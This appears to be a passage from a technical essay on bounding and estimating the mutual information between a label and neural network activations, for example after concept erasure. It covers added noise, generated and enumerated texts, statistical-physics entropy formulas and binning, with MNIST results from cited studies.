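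Many studies of neural networks add noise only to measure mutual information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several that add noise or round the activations for this calculation but leave the network itself unchanged. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, train and test their networks without noise and assume a small amount in the calculation, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues instead required the randomness to be part of the network's normal operation. They trained networks with Gaussian noise on every hidden neuron, so that the measured information describes the network that makes the predictions.

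They also measured how the noise affects accuracy. The table shows the average number of errors on MNIST validation images for a four-layer network whose neurons output values between −1 and 1.

| Noise σ | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Small noise does no harm here, but it gives an upper bound too loose to be useful. At σ = 0.1, the formula (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²) gives more than 3 bits per neuron. These networks were also trained with noise, and I expect a language model trained without it to tolerate less.

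Even when the noise is in use, the bound limits the information that gets through only if the later layers receive nothing except the noisy activation and the noise does not average out over repeated runs. In a transformer, the later layers can also read the activations at other positions in the text, which may reveal the same label. If someone can process the same text 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the noisy activations divides σ by 10 and raises the bound for the whole text from 29.4 to 2,048 bits.

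### Generating the texts

Noise is unnecessary if we know the probability of each text under each label. We can arrange this by having a language model write the texts, with one prompt for each label. The model assigns a probability to every next token, and multiplying these along a text gives p(t|c), as long as we use the same sampling settings for the calculation as for the generation. The marginal is again a short sum over labels, and Bayes' rule then gives the exact label probabilities, so H(C) minus their average entropy estimates I(C;T). For any activation computed from the text, with or without an eraser,

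I(C;f(A)) ≤ I(C;A) ≤ I(C;T)

This is a valid upper bound for a deterministic network, and it needs no density over activations. It is lower than H(C) only if the same text could come from either label. For example, suppose each text has ten words, and each word is independently one of two kinds. The first kind has a probability of 60% under one label and 40% under the other. A single word carries 0.029 bits about the label and the whole text carries 0.247 bits, so no network can extract more than that from the text.

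The formula for I(C;T) does not include the eraser, so the bound is 0.247 bits whether we erase nothing or replace every activation with a zero vector. Different texts almost surely give different activations, so 0.247 bits is also the exact information before erasure.

Generated texts are more useful for testing the measurement methods. If a probe on the original activations reaches a lower bound of 0.24 bits, we know it misses at most 0.007 bits. This guarantee does not apply to the erased activations, where the remaining information may take a form that the probe misses.

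#### Listing every text

We can also restrict the generator to a set of texts small enough to list in full, for example by filling fixed sentence templates. If there are 3,600 possible sentences for each label, the Gaussian mixtures include every text in the population, so we can compute the mutual information between the label and the noisy activation exactly, apart from numerical error. The calculation averages the entropy of the label probabilities over random draws of a text and its noise. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.005 bits in any number of dimensions.

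This removes the need for exponentially many texts, and here the result does depend on the eraser. But the result holds only for those sentences. An eraser that merges "she is a nurse" with "he is a nurse" may fail on a real biography that reveals gender through the name of a school.

#### Synthetic data from a known model

Controlling the data does not by itself make the density of the activations computable. Gabrié and colleagues point out that computing the entropy is intractable in most cases, even for a known distribution. They use a formula from statistical physics that reduces computing the entropy of a very wide layer to an optimisation over a few variables.

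In one of the paper's setups, a generator network turns a simple random code into a data point, and a second network learns to recover the code. The formula can then track the information through the layers during training. However, it assumes that the weight matrices are independent of each other and have no preferred directions, and the paper proves it only for a two-layer network with random Gaussian weights. To stay close to the assumption, the experiments fix most of each weight matrix and train only its singular values, which set how much it stretches each direction. The weights of an ordinary trained language model need not satisfy the assumption, so the formula would give only an estimate there, without a guarantee.

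### Rounding into a few cells

Counting fails for raw activations because almost every vector is unique. It works if we divide the space into a small number of cells and record only the cell B that each activation falls into. With 16 cells and 7,200 texts, the average cell holds 450 texts, so we can count how often each label occurs there and estimate I(C;B) directly from the counts. When the true value is zero, this estimate is only about 0.0015 bits too high on average.

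*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats this kind of rounding, or binning, as another way of adding noise. It has the same limitation, because a low count-based estimate does not limit the information in the activation itself. Suppose an erased coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and is split into 16 equal cells, and the label is +1 in the left half of every cell and −1 in the right half. Each cell then contains both labels equally often, so the estimate is 0 bits. With 32 cells it is 1 bit. A later layer that receives the exact coordinate could learn to read the label from it.

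More cells reveal more detail, but there are soon too many to count. In 768 dimensions, even two cells per coordinate make 2^768 combinations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues used two cells per neuron in their MNIST network, recording only whether each output was positive. For 10,000 images, the entropy of the resulting patterns was close to its maximum of ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer and throughout training. Nearly every image had its own pattern, so the mutual information calculated from a table of labels by pattern would be about one bit for any balanced binary label, even one assigned by coin flips.

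Their smaller network shows how much the measured information can depend on cell size. The network received 4,096 equally likely inputs, and its true information about the input stayed at ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, throughout training. The measured information changed during training when the cells were coarse but approached this constant when they were fine. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned figure measures how tightly the activations cluster, whereas earlier studies had interpreted its changes as the network discarding information.

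As with noise, the figure becomes a limit on what the later layers can use if the network uses the rounded value. We could fix 16 representative vectors using separate data, replace each activation with the nearest one, and pass only that vector to the later layers. Whatever those layers compute, they would then have at most I(C;B) bits about the label, and at most 4 bits about the text, since there are only 16 possible vectors.
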